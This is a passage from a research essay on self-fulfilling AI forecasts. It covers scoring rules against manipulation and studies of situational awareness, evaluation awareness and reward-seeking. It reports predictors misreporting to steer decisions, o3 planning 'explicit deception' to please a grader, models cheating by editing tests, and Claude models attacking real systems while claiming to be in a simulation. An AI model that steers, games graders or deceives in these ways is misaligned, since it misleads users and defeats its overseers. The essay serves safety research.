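Other AI systems cause a more serious problem. Suppose a rival newspaper uses its own model to guess what the first newspaper's predictor would have said, and prints the guess. If the guess is good, depositors react as if they had read the hidden forecast, and the only accurate forecast is again 0.6. The predictor's answer still bears on whether the bank fails, even though nobody has read it. Hubinger and colleagues see no clean way to make a predictor ignore every situation of this kind. They conclude that users probably have to ask about worlds with no powerful AI systems, which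 are even less like the world the forecast's readers live in.

### Questions about the past

A forecast cannot change an event that is already over, so another proposal is to ask only about times before the predictor existed. Hubinger and colleagues describe two versions. In one, users ask about the time between the last item in the training data and when the predictor was built. This period is short, and relying on it limits both the training data and the questions. In the other, users describe a past that differs from the real one and ask how it would have continued. This could cover long periods and even yield research that people in that past might have done, but the predictions may drift back towards the real history in the training data.

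Both versions work only if the predictor knows that the time in question is in its past. Otherwise, it could still choose an answer for its supposed effect on events.

If a predictor has information about its place in time, it also has the information that somebody built it, and it may have details of its size, its design and how much data it was trained on. It could treat these as facts that every history must lead to. If asked about an alternative 1990s in which computing research stalled, it might keep predicting discoveries that revive the research. The predicted history could then include the predictor itself, which would make the forecast depend on itself again. This could happen earlier than in reality, because the time needed to build the predictor could differ between histories.

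The resulting prophecy might be self-fulfilling only in the imagined history, which Hubinger and colleagues consider a potentially acceptable failure. It would be dangerous if the predictor found answers that are self-fulfilling in many different worlds, including ours. A similar problem arises if the imagined history doesn't contain the predictor but does contain models trained in much the same way. The predictor may predict that those models will give the same answers it does, and so choose answers that would come true if they all gave them.

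A newspaper also can't get most of what it needs by asking only about the past, because depositors want to know what will happen on Friday. A printed estimate of a bank's losses last month could still start a run, even though it could not change those losses.

More recent proposals for forecasting the real future have the same difficulty. In *Recursive forecasting* (2026), Arun suggests how to get long-range forecasts from an AI that cares only about near-term reward. In August the AI predicts its September forecast, in September it predicts its October forecast, and so on, and only the last forecast is checked against the event. Arun warns that the forecasts could fulfil themselves. If several AI companies ask whether their competitors will stay cautious and the AI predicts a race, each may speed up because it expects the others to. Arun notes that unread worlds and lonely causal decision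 theory have problems of their own and would at least need modification here. One reason is that a world without the forecaster has no September forecast to compare with the August one.

### A forecast for each possible response

The user can ask what will happen after each possible response, rather than imagining a world where nobody responds. A forecast affects an event through what people do about it, so a forecast that already specifies what they do cannot affect the event that way.

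The intensive care unit from the first section could ask the predictor for the risk of death both with and without extra care. The accurate answers are 20% and 90%. Given both numbers, the hospital would provide the care. With no 70% threshold, the predictor would have no incentive to distort its answers.

But the predictor can now influence which response the hospital picks, as Hudson shows with this example. If the predictor is honest, patients get the care, and the predictor's expected Brier loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it instead reports that the risk with care is 95%, the hospital withholds the care, and the predictor's accurate forecast of 90% for untreated patients has an expected loss of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The false report lowers the predictor's loss by 0.07, and nobody discovers that it is false because no patient receives the care it describes.

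Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general for a single predictor. They considered scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, so the designer doesn't have to specify which outcomes are good. Under any such rule, a decision maker who always takes the action that looks best cannot rely on the predictor to report which action is best.

Hudson discusses two earlier ways to avoid the result. A decision maker can give every action some chance of being chosen and compensate by increasing the reward for forecasts about unlikely actions. The hospital would then sometimes withhold care that it knows would save lives. The decision maker can instead reward the predictor according to how good the outcome is. That requires a measure of what people value, and if people report this themselves, the predictor may benefit from influencing their reports.

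### Scoring two predictors against each other

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* adds a second predictor and scores each on its own accuracy minus the other's, so the two scores sum to zero. With more than two predictors, each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the rest.

The expected Brier loss from the first section, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), shows why this works. Here q is the true risk after the action that the hospital takes. When the hospital subtracts A's loss from B's, the uncertainty term q(1 − q) cancels, and A's expected score is

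(p_B − q)² − (p_A − q)².

The uncertainty term rewarded the steering predictor for announcing a bank run, and it rewards the lone hospital predictor for preventing treatment. Without that term, neither A nor B benefits from a more predictable outcome, and A can gain only by being closer to the truth than B.

The hospital also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. In Hudson's main version, it believes the more favourable forecast for each action, which here is the one with the lower risk of death. The table shows what happens when the predictors misreport.

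| Risk with care (A, B) | Risk without care (A, B) | Hospital's choice | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.9 | Care | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.9 | Care | −0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.95, 0.95 | 0.9, 0.9 | No care | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.9 | No care | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1 | No care | 0 | 0 |

If only A predicts that the care is dangerous, the hospital relies on B's forecast, gives the care and finds out that A was wrong. If both predict that it is dangerous, the hospital withholds the care and both score 0, but either could gain 0.56 by giving an accurate forecast. If both predict that patients do well without care, either could gain 0.64 by correcting its forecast, even though the hospital would make the same choice.

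Hudson proves that this holds generally when all the predictors know the true probabilities. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action it would choose if it knew those probabilities, and all predictors are honest about that action. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those of this zero-sum form can achieve these results. Other ways of scoring predictors are therefore unlikely to produce honest conditional forecasts by accident.

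The guarantee is weaker for actions that nobody takes. At the hospital, both predictors could say that death is certain without care, and under the Brier score neither would gain by correcting the other. The logarithmic score prevents this because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who calls death certain when a patient survives. B could claim a risk of 19% without care, get the hospital to withhold care, and win by an unlimited margin. A decision maker that wants strict honesty about several actions can choose at random among those it finds acceptable, without risking a disastrous one.

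An action may also be described too vaguely. "Go to a restaurant" doesn't specify what the diner orders, so a predictor could still influence the meal. Describing actions in great detail solves this but can make the list enormous. Hudson proves that the user can find the best action by repeatedly splitting the list in half and asking which half to choose from, so about 10 comparisons are enough for 1,000 actions. If a predictor first guesses which action the user will end up taking, one comparison between that action and all the others is enough.

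The method is harder to apply to the newspaper's forecast than to the hospital's because thousands of depositors respond to the newspaper's forecast, and each decides separately. No single reader can ask for a forecast for each combination of the depositors' decisions and then choose which combination happens. A regulator deciding whether to guarantee the bank could use the method, as long as the depositors don't see the forecasts.

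Zero-sum scoring is less effective when the forecast is published. Suppose A publishes p and B then privately forecasts f(p), the risk that publication produces. A's expected score is −(p − f(p))², so at the original bank A loses 0.04 by announcing that a run is certain and nothing by announcing 0.6. This favours honest forecasts, but at the three-depositor bank 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854 all score 0. A predictor that prefers failing banks could therefore publish 0.854 without lowering its score.

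### What the experiments found

Hudson tested the method on small networks in an artificial decision problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually chose the action that looked best given the forecasts. Hudson deliberately rewarded manipulation during training by letting the gradient run through the effect of a forecast on that choice.

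Networks trained alone learned to manipulate the decision maker into choosing predictable actions, which made them the most accurate about whichever action it took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results levelled off early. Networks trained with zero-sum scoring kept improving on both measures of accuracy, and the decision maker did better with them. These differences were statistically significant.

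One version of the method trained each network against a frozen copy of itself. Since the copy makes the same forecasts, the difference between their scores is zero for every action, so the network gains nothing by changing the decision maker's choice and training pushes it only towards accuracy. This has nearly the same effect on learning as a stop-gradient on the choice. The other version produced two slightly different forecasts from one network by randomly switching off some of its units, and trained each against the other.

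In a second experiment, Hudson took networks that had already learned to manipulate and tried to train them to stop. Removing the gradient through the decision maker's choice, which Hudson compares to training on historical data, reduced the manipulation. Training against an identical copy worked about equally well. Training on two slightly different forecasts reduced manipulation faster and further, and its advantage over removing the gradient was statistically significant. Hudson suggests that small differences between the forecasts create an incentive for the more accurate one to get its action chosen, which exposes errors that would otherwise go untested.

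These results are encouraging about the mechanism, but the networks were too simple for the problem of use after training to arise. A language model can learn to tell training questions from live ones, whereas these networks had no information about whether a forecast would affect anyone, so they could not learn to be honest in training and manipulative afterward.

### Unequal knowledge and untrained incentives

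The theorem assumes that all the predictors have the same information. Suppose that B wrongly believes the risk of death is 50% with care and 40% without it, while A knows that the true risks are 20% and 90%. If both report what they believe, the hospital gives the care and A's expected score is 0.3² = 0.09. If A instead reports a 95% risk with care, the hospital relies on B's numbers and withholds the care. A's honest forecast for untreated patients then gives it an expected score of 0.5² = 0.25. A has steered the hospital towards the action whose outcome B predicts less accurately, and B, given its beliefs, has no reason to change its report.

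Using two copies of one model would keep the predictors' knowledge nearly equal, and the small disagreements in Hudson's experiments did not lead to dishonesty. But copies could also weaken the competition. If a predictor expects its copy to tell the same lie, it expects to score 0 whether it lies or not. It would gain nothing by lying, but the risk of exposure by an honest rival would no longer deter it.

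Zero-sum scoring mainly addresses a predictor that searches for the forecast with the best expected score. It helps only if that score is the zero-sum one.

Training on resolved questions cannot teach predictor A to aim at beating its rival, B, rather than at making the world predictable. A's reward is B's loss minus its own. When A's forecast affects neither the event nor B's forecast, B's loss is a constant with respect to A, so A receives exactly the same gradient as it would from the ordinary Brier score, whichever goal it has. In online discussion of the work, Hudson doubted that any training regime restricted to data that forecasts cannot affect could instil incentives that carry over as desired to cases where forecasts do have an effect.

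Hudson suggested including training cases where the forecasts have real influence. Developers could simulate decision problems in which a simple AI system acts on the forecasts, and score the predictors against each other on them. Older models could generate many such problems cheaply. The predictor might learn to be honest only in problems that look simulated, although Hudson thought this would be a somewhat unnatural way to generalise.

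## From knowing about one's deployment to acting on it, 2023 to 2026

A predictor that is honest only on problems that look simulated has to notice which problems are real and have a reason to answer them differently. Since 2023, researchers have measured such abilities in language models, mostly on tasks other than forecasting. Dividing the path from training to steering into four steps makes their results easier to compare.

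| Link | What the predictor does |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | It has learned that people read and act on forecasts like its own |
| Recognition | It recognises that this applies to the forecast it is making now |
| Use | It takes its readers' reaction into account when forming the forecast |
| Steering | It picks the forecast for what publishing it will bring about |

A predictor that lacks knowledge, recognition or use publishes 0.3 for the original bank. One that has all three publishes 0.6 if it solves for a consistent answer without steering, and 1 if it steers for accuracy. A forecast of 0.3 doesn't show which of the three is missing, so it helps to test them separately.

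### Acting on a description

The easiest step to accept is that a model can know about its deployment, because language models learn from text that includes news about polls, bank runs and AI forecasters. It is less obvious that a fact a model has only read about in training will change what it does when the prompt doesn't mention it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) called the ability to use such facts out-of-context reasoning and tested it with seven invented chatbots.

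Each chatbot had one habit. Pangolin replied in German, for example, and Aardvark gave the international calling code of a country. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on written descriptions of these habits. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data.) The descriptions contained no examples of Pangolin's replies. The researchers then prompted the model with Pangolin's name and a question in English, and checked whether it replied in German.

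When the training data repeated each description 300 times in the same words, the model behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. When the data contained 300 paraphrases of each description, it did so 17% of the time. Adding examples of other chatbots at work helped only when the data also included paraphrases. With both paraphrases and examples, larger models did better than smaller ones in the two model families tested. Even the smallest models could learn to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but they were much worse at acting on them.

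In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only the company that made Pangolin, so the model had to combine one document about who made Pangolin with another about how Pangolin talks. The best model succeeded 9% of the time. A predictor might face the same kind of task if it learned from one article that a newspaper prints its forecasts and from another that the newspaper's readers panic easily.

These percentages come from very old models, so the pattern matters more than the numbers. Descriptions began to affect behaviour when they were worded in many ways, and the effect grew with model size. The web describes self-fulfilling forecasts in many wordings too.

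The experiment largely doesn't test recognition, because the prompt told the model which chatbot to be. Berglund and colleagues illustrate the missing step with a story in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine, but doesn't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. They define a model as situationally aware if it has detailed knowledge of how models like it are developed, can recognise which stage of development it is in, and knows that all this is about itself. Maxwell's dualist predictor has the first kind of knowledge but lacks the last. The researchers thought that models like GPT-3 had weak situational awareness at best, but found it plausible that a larger model would acquire it from text prediction alone, because a detailed picture of the world would eventually include the model itself.

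Such a model would have to sort true claims about itself from false ones. In a second experiment, two invented news sources disagreed about what each chatbot did, and other training examples showed which source was right. When one source was right for 75% of the chatbots, the model sided with it 92% of the time on chatbots for which it had seen no such examples. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers how reliable each source is because that best explains the data.

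In a third experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a 7-billion-parameter model with up to 1 point for writing a positive film review and 10 points for answering in German, though the prompt was in English and never mentioned German. A model that had not been trained on text about Pangolin never found the German bonus and levelled off at a reward of 0.94. A model that had been trained on such text, and had Pangolin's name in its prompt, was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps and reached a reward of 9.16. It kept answering in German even when the prompt named other chatbots.

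Reading about a strategy can therefore lead a model to try it, and training then reinforces the strategy if it is rewarded. In the product-launch example from the 2019 debate, published forecasts of 0.7 and 0.01 were both correct, but 0.01 had a much lower expected loss. If a developer mistakenly rewarded a predictor for its published forecasts, a predictor that only tried forecasts near 0.7 would never discover the better score. One that had read about pessimistic forecasts making new products fail might try a low forecast, and training would reinforce it. A training-only cut withholds that reward, so a predictor can learn to steer in this way only if the cut fails.

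### Facts that no document states

A developer could try to break the knowledge link by deleting every document that mentions the predictor or its readers. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues, shows why this might not be enough. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on documents that gave the distances and directions between Paris and other cities, but called Paris only "City 50337". Every named city was at least 2,000 kilometres from Paris. When asked afterwards which country City 50337 was in, or what people there ate, the model often answered correctly, without writing out any reasoning.

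In other tasks, models that had seen only individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased, and models that had seen only a function's inputs and outputs could write down its definition. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the same examples in the prompt, the models did worse. This suggests that the models worked out the hidden facts during training, not when answering. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 in every task where the researchers compared them, but the ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions.

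The coin task is the closest to forecasting, since it requires a model to average over more than a hundred single outcomes. A predictor could similarly use many records of warnings and runs to learn how strongly depositors react to published warnings, even if no document gave a figure. It would still face the statistical limits that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues described, because it can't infer an effect that the records don't identify. Facts about the predictor itself are harder to infer from old data, because events from before it existed contain no trace of its forecasts. Deletion therefore has a better chance of keeping those facts from the predictor.

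### What models know about themselves

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, directly tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. It contains over 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). In one category, the model reads a short text and must say whether the text comes from an evaluation or from real use.

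In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models could also describe habits that nobody had described to them. After fine-tuning on examples of risky economic choices, a model would call itself a risk-taker, although the training data never labelled any choice as risky. If training had left a predictor with a habit of steering, perhaps people could learn about the habit by asking the predictor.

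In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what such fine-tuning changes inside a 12-billion-parameter model. In many cases, it in effect added nearly the same list of numbers to the model's internal activity, whatever the input. For a model trained to make safe choices, the added numbers pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering" in several languages. The researchers suggest that the original model already has a general concept of caution, which many of its parts use, and that fine-tuning strengthens this concept. If so, fine-tuning would change both the model's choices and its description of itself, without the model having observed its own behaviour.

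Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that models could learn a habit and describe it accurately after a change to a single layer, made with the simplest available kind of add-on. Models trained on risky choices described themselves accurately in every test answer, and models trained to write insecure code did so in 85%. The internal changes behind the two habits were almost unrelated, and applying one model's change to questions about the other habit produced an accurate self-description only 10% to 22% of the time. An accurate answer about one habit is therefore weak evidence that the model would describe another as accurately.

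A model may find it harder to report a habit that appears only under certain conditions. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when a trigger phrase was present. It learned this almost perfectly, including on new examples of the same kind, but when they asked it about having a trigger, it did worse than the model they had started from. Betley's group had more success with a similar test. A predictor that steers only on live questions has this kind of conditional habit, so its answers about steering would be least reliable for the behavior that matters most.

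Researchers also disagree about whether models have any special knowledge of themselves. *Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models trained to predict their own hypothetical behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data, and that their predictions changed when the researchers changed the models' behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict how they would behave in nine evaluations, including tests of giving in to pushback and lying under pressure. When the models were given only a general description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But the same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated better, at 0.28, as did other models' predictions about themselves,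 at 0.35.

The two findings differ partly because the 2024 models had special training in self-prediction. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training improved predictions of the behaviour it covered, but also changed that behaviour and did not carry over widely to others. In most cases, then, a model asked about itself seems to draw on a general theory of AI assistants. Models also gave flattering answers, estimating their own rates of harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

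A general theory of AI forecasters may still be good enough for a predictor to model its own influence. Suppose the newspaper's predictor guesses from such a theory that it will publish 0.4 for the original bank. It then forecasts 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and the true risk after publication is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. Its guess was off by 0.1, but its forecast is off by only 0.05. Steering requires even less self-knowledge, because a predictor that compares possible forecasts by their results needs to know how readers would react to each one, but not which one it will choose. Poor self-knowledge therefore does little to prevent steering, and it makes the predictor's own assurances less useful.

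### Telling a test from real use

Most recent work on recognition concerns evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. A predictor would need something close to this ability, though it could also consider the narrower question of whether anyone will act on its answer. Joe Needham and colleagues made the first large measurement of evaluation awareness in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts of models at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model they tested performed well above chance but below a simple human baseline.

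*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, and later models probably do better still.

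Suppose a steering predictor distinguishes training questions from live ones with a score of 0.89, using a signal that follows a bell curve of the same width for each kind. If it treats every question as whichever kind is likelier, it mistakes about 19% of each for the other. Earlier, a predictor that steered at full strength lost an extra 0.49 on every training question it misclassified as live, so this one would have an extra training loss of about 0.09, which training could easily correct. If it instead steered only above a threshold that 1% of training questions pass, the extra loss would be about 0.005, and it would still steer on about 28% of live questions. Imperfect recognition therefore limits how often a predictor can steer without giving training much to correct, but it doesn't prevent steering. Resolved questions about old events are also probably easier to recognise than the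 transcripts in these tests.

The measurements have weaknesses that probably matter more for ranking models than for the overall finding. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in the models' ratings of real transcripts came from which model had written the transcript. The ratings also depended on how the question was worded. GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of some transcripts as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when asked where the same transcripts came from. So a model may recognise its situation under one description and miss it under another. Li and colleagues also stress that they measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. They did not test whether models consider the matter unprompted and act on it.

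Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the models' internal activity instead of asking them. They found a pattern that distinguishes "You are talking to a real user" from "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then checked whether it also separated real conversations from questions in a standard honesty test. It did, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer of each of six models. For two of these models, both from the Olmo 3 family, the researchers could also examine versions that had learned only by predicting text, before any training as an assistant. The distinction was already present in these versions and became stronger with the first stage of assistant training.

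This is the most direct evidence that purely predictive training can produce part of the recognition link. It does not show that the network applies the distinction to itself, since exam questions differ from ordinary conversation in many ways that help predict text. At least 93.9% of the models' answers contained no mention of being tested, and the strength of the internal pattern barely predicted which answers did mention it. But when the researchers strengthened the pattern in four of the models, most of the four more often mentioned being tested. A developer who waited for a predictor to mention its readers could therefore miss internal information that affects its answers.

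### Models that misjudged what was real

Sorting transcripts is easier than applying the same judgement during a task. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

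In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to the main public repository for Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of the evidence it had seen, without the preceding task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

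This failure may have happened partly because a model gave little weight to evidence it had about its situation, and not only because it failed to recognize that situation. Anthropic at first said that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew such claims because they rested on what the models had written. When its researchers edited the record to make a simulation less plausible, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of real harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. At several points it had written that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

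The other models failed in different ways. An internal research model tested at length whether its internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns started from nearby points it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

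These incidents are evidence against the idea that a capable model knows exactly when its actions have consequences and waits until then to act. Claude Mythos 5 had every clue it needed to tell that its situation was real, but still wrote that it was in a simulation. A steering predictor that mistook a live question for a simulated one would publish the same harmless 0.3 that it gives in training.

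But the mistakes were systematic. Anthropic found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue with their task. If a predictor's aim can bias its judgement of its situation in the same way, recognition and steering are not independent, and multiplying separate probabilities for each link won't give a sound estimate of the risk. However, this evidence comes from agents that worked for 10 to 34 hours on instructions to break into something. A predictor that answers one question and stops has much less opportunity to reason its way to a convenient belief.

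### Implanting opposed beliefs about the grader

This evidence barely tests the steering link, because a model may know its situation and use that knowledge without choosing its answers for their results. The strongest evidence on how models choose comes from reinforcement learning, where a grader, usually an automatic program, scores what the model produces. A model might learn to do what its developers intended or whatever it thinks the grader rewards, and the two are indistinguishable as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

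Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model might disbelieve it or take it for a test. The researchers had seen models suspect a test, including one that followed the user's preferred style because it thought the conflict with the grader's preference was a trap.

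The researchers relied on out-of-context reasoning instead. A language model wrote thousands of invented memos, news articles, style guides and papers describing a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy then wrote code from prompts that mentioned neither preference. The documents described only what people preferred and graders rewarded, never how AI models behaved, so that the models would have no behavior to imitate.

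The documents had to include both the grader's preference and the users', because in preliminary experiments with a single preference, models treated it as one that others shared. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotation marks may start using them because it predicts that its users will like them too. Stating that users want the opposite rules out this explanation.

If r is the rate of a behaviour, its log-odds are ln(r/(1 − r)). The measure of reward-seeking is the difference

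log-odds when the grader wants the behaviour and its rival does not − log-odds when the preferences are reversed.

A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. Log-odds make rare behaviours comparable with common ones.

The researchers first tried the method on models whose preferences they knew. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks the method identified the right target every time. It was less successful with the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to how that model was trained, since the original already leaned towards the grader. This is plausible, but it also means the method's result for any single model is less trustworthy than a comparison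 between two versions of the same model.

The main experiment made such a comparison using four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding-style features, two directions and the six possible pairings of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. They included European Union law as a control because it has no natural role in the model's situation.

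Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. Which side they took in conflicts among those three changed comparatively little, so later models had not simply become more responsive to documents about what anybody wants. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming tasks and on one of the longer ones, but results were mixed on two others.

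A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task completed.

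| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief that the grader rewarded completion about doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by about 68 for the late version. In a transcript the researchers chose as an example, the late version recalled that the leadership would treat a broken promise as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, and planned what it called "explicit deception". The pattern was similar in a task where the model could falsify reports.

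The method also worked on models the researchers had not trained. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had taught gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. This training raised the model's average shift towards the grader's preference on one style feature from 33 percentage points to 86. A second model, Kimi K2.5, had taken to cheating less readily, and its shift rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned this kind of cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than one way to cheat.

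Højmark and colleagues looked for other explanations of the trend in o3, such as later versions absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer, and found none that accounted for it. But the evidence comes from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short coding tasks. Models sometimes failed to recall the implanted beliefs while working, so a small difference could mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to instill the beliefs. These problems make the size of the effect uncertain, but they don't easily explain a gap as wide as 87% against 9%.

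### From graders to forecasts

A reward-seeker chooses its output for the results it will bring, as a predictor does when it steers. If the late version of o3 carried this habit over to forecasting, its answer for the original bank would depend on how it thought it would be scored. If it believed a grader would compare its published forecast with what happened to the bank, it would announce that a run was certain. On a resolved question it would give the same answer as an honest predictor, 0.3, which is the underspecification that Hubinger and colleagues described.

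But a reward-seeker that correctly understood a training-only cut would have no reason to steer. Under the counterfactual oracle's random draw, only hidden answers earn a reward, so such a model would answer 0.3 and gain nothing by frightening depositors. The danger comes from a model that is wrong about which answers are rewarded, or that has learned to care about looking accurate even when its answers aren't scored. The Claude incidents show that a model can stay wrong about its situation for hours. Højmark and colleagues add that when no grader is present, wanting to please one doesn't determine how a reward-seeker acts, so nobody can say what it would do.

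Purely predictive training may produce less of this habit. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out its own answers, and the training program strengthens whatever led to a high score. The model meets many graders with different flaws, so working out what the current grader rewards helps almost everywhere. A model that learns to predict text doesn't try out answers. The training program shows it the next word and raises the probability it gives that word, regardless of what the model would have written. The scoring rule is fixed and proper, so representing the grader would not improve the forecast.

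That argument is about incentives, and the o3 experiment can't confirm it because even the earliest version had already been through some reinforcement learning, which left no purely predictive model for comparison. A model could also acquire the habit from text prediction alone. The web now contains a lot of writing about models that game their graders, some of it written by such models. A predictor trained on this text could come to expect an AI forecaster to choose numbers that make it look good, and then produce those numbers itself. Bunthut's predictor did this because of its beliefs about the box on the desk.

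Reinforcement learning on resolved questions, which AlphaBet and similar systems use, falls between the two. The model is rewarded for its answers, but the reward is proper and the events are over, so the grader rewards only accuracy. The model therefore gets no practice in satisfying a grader at the expense of the truth. Its starting point may matter more than this training. If a developer builds a forecaster from a general-purpose model already trained at length to satisfy graders on programming tasks, the forecaster may keep that habit, because accurate answers to old questions also satisfy the grader.

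## Language-model forecasters and how to test them for steering, 2024 to 2026

Developers build forecasters by taking language models that have learned to predict existing text and training them further on questions with known answers. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes an early version of this further training. The model writes pairs of reasoned forecasts for the same question, a program ranks the two forecasts in each pair by how close they are to the outcome, and fine-tuning moves the model towards the better ones.

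Most later systems use reinforcement learning. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model writes four separate lines of reasoning about each event, each ending in a probability. Once the outcome is known, each forecast gets a logarithmic score, and training strengthens the reasoning behind those that beat the average of the four. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues also let the model gather its own evidence by searching the web, reading pages and looking up financial data, while filters remove anything published after the question's cutoff date. They trained it on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, using the Brier score as the reward. On 265 test questions, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 (a loss of 0.254 against 0.256) and cost about a twentieth as much to run.

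In practice, this cuts the link from forecast to outcome only during training. No forecast that Afifi and colleagues' agent made then could have changed the outcome it was scored on.

A proper reward doesn't guarantee honest probabilities, however. Ye and colleagues show that a common step in this kind of training, which divides the rewards in each group of forecasts by their spread, can distort the reported probabilities on questions with several possible answers. This can also happen with only two answers, as in the bank example. Suppose a model tries forecasts of 0.29 and 0.31 when the true risk of a run is 0.3. If a run happens, the higher forecast scores better by 0.028, and if not, the lower one scores better by 0.012. The two advantages cancel when weighted by how often each outcome happens. Dividing by the spread makes them the same size, so training favours the lower forecast, which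 scores better 70% of the time, and pushes the model towards 0. *Future-as-Label* avoids the problem by subtracting the group's average without dividing by the spread.

### Where the cut leaks

Some forecasters already bet on live questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, reports that one company's system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. Bets move prices, and other people and programs read those prices. If a company trains its model on the profits, the reward reflects any effect the bets had on the market.

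The effects of published forecasts also end up in later training data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes an outcome feedback loop, in which defaults that a lender's own predictions helped cause enter the next model's training set. A newspaper's archive could have the same effect. A model trained on the bank runs that followed published forecasts of 0.6, but not on the forecasts themselves, would predict 0.6 even when nobody would read its forecast and the true risk was 0.3.

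The third leak is selection. Developers enter their systems in public competitions on unresolved questions and can keep whichever version ranks highest. Hudson points out that this can favour influence even when no gradient does. The leak is probably small for now, because hardly anyone changes their plans over one competition entry about an election or an unemployment figure. It would grow if forecasts guided decisions. Astral Codex Ten predicts that businesses will ask AI forecasters how much a new product line will earn before starting it, and a pessimistic answer can easily be self-fulfilling.

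### Level with the best humans

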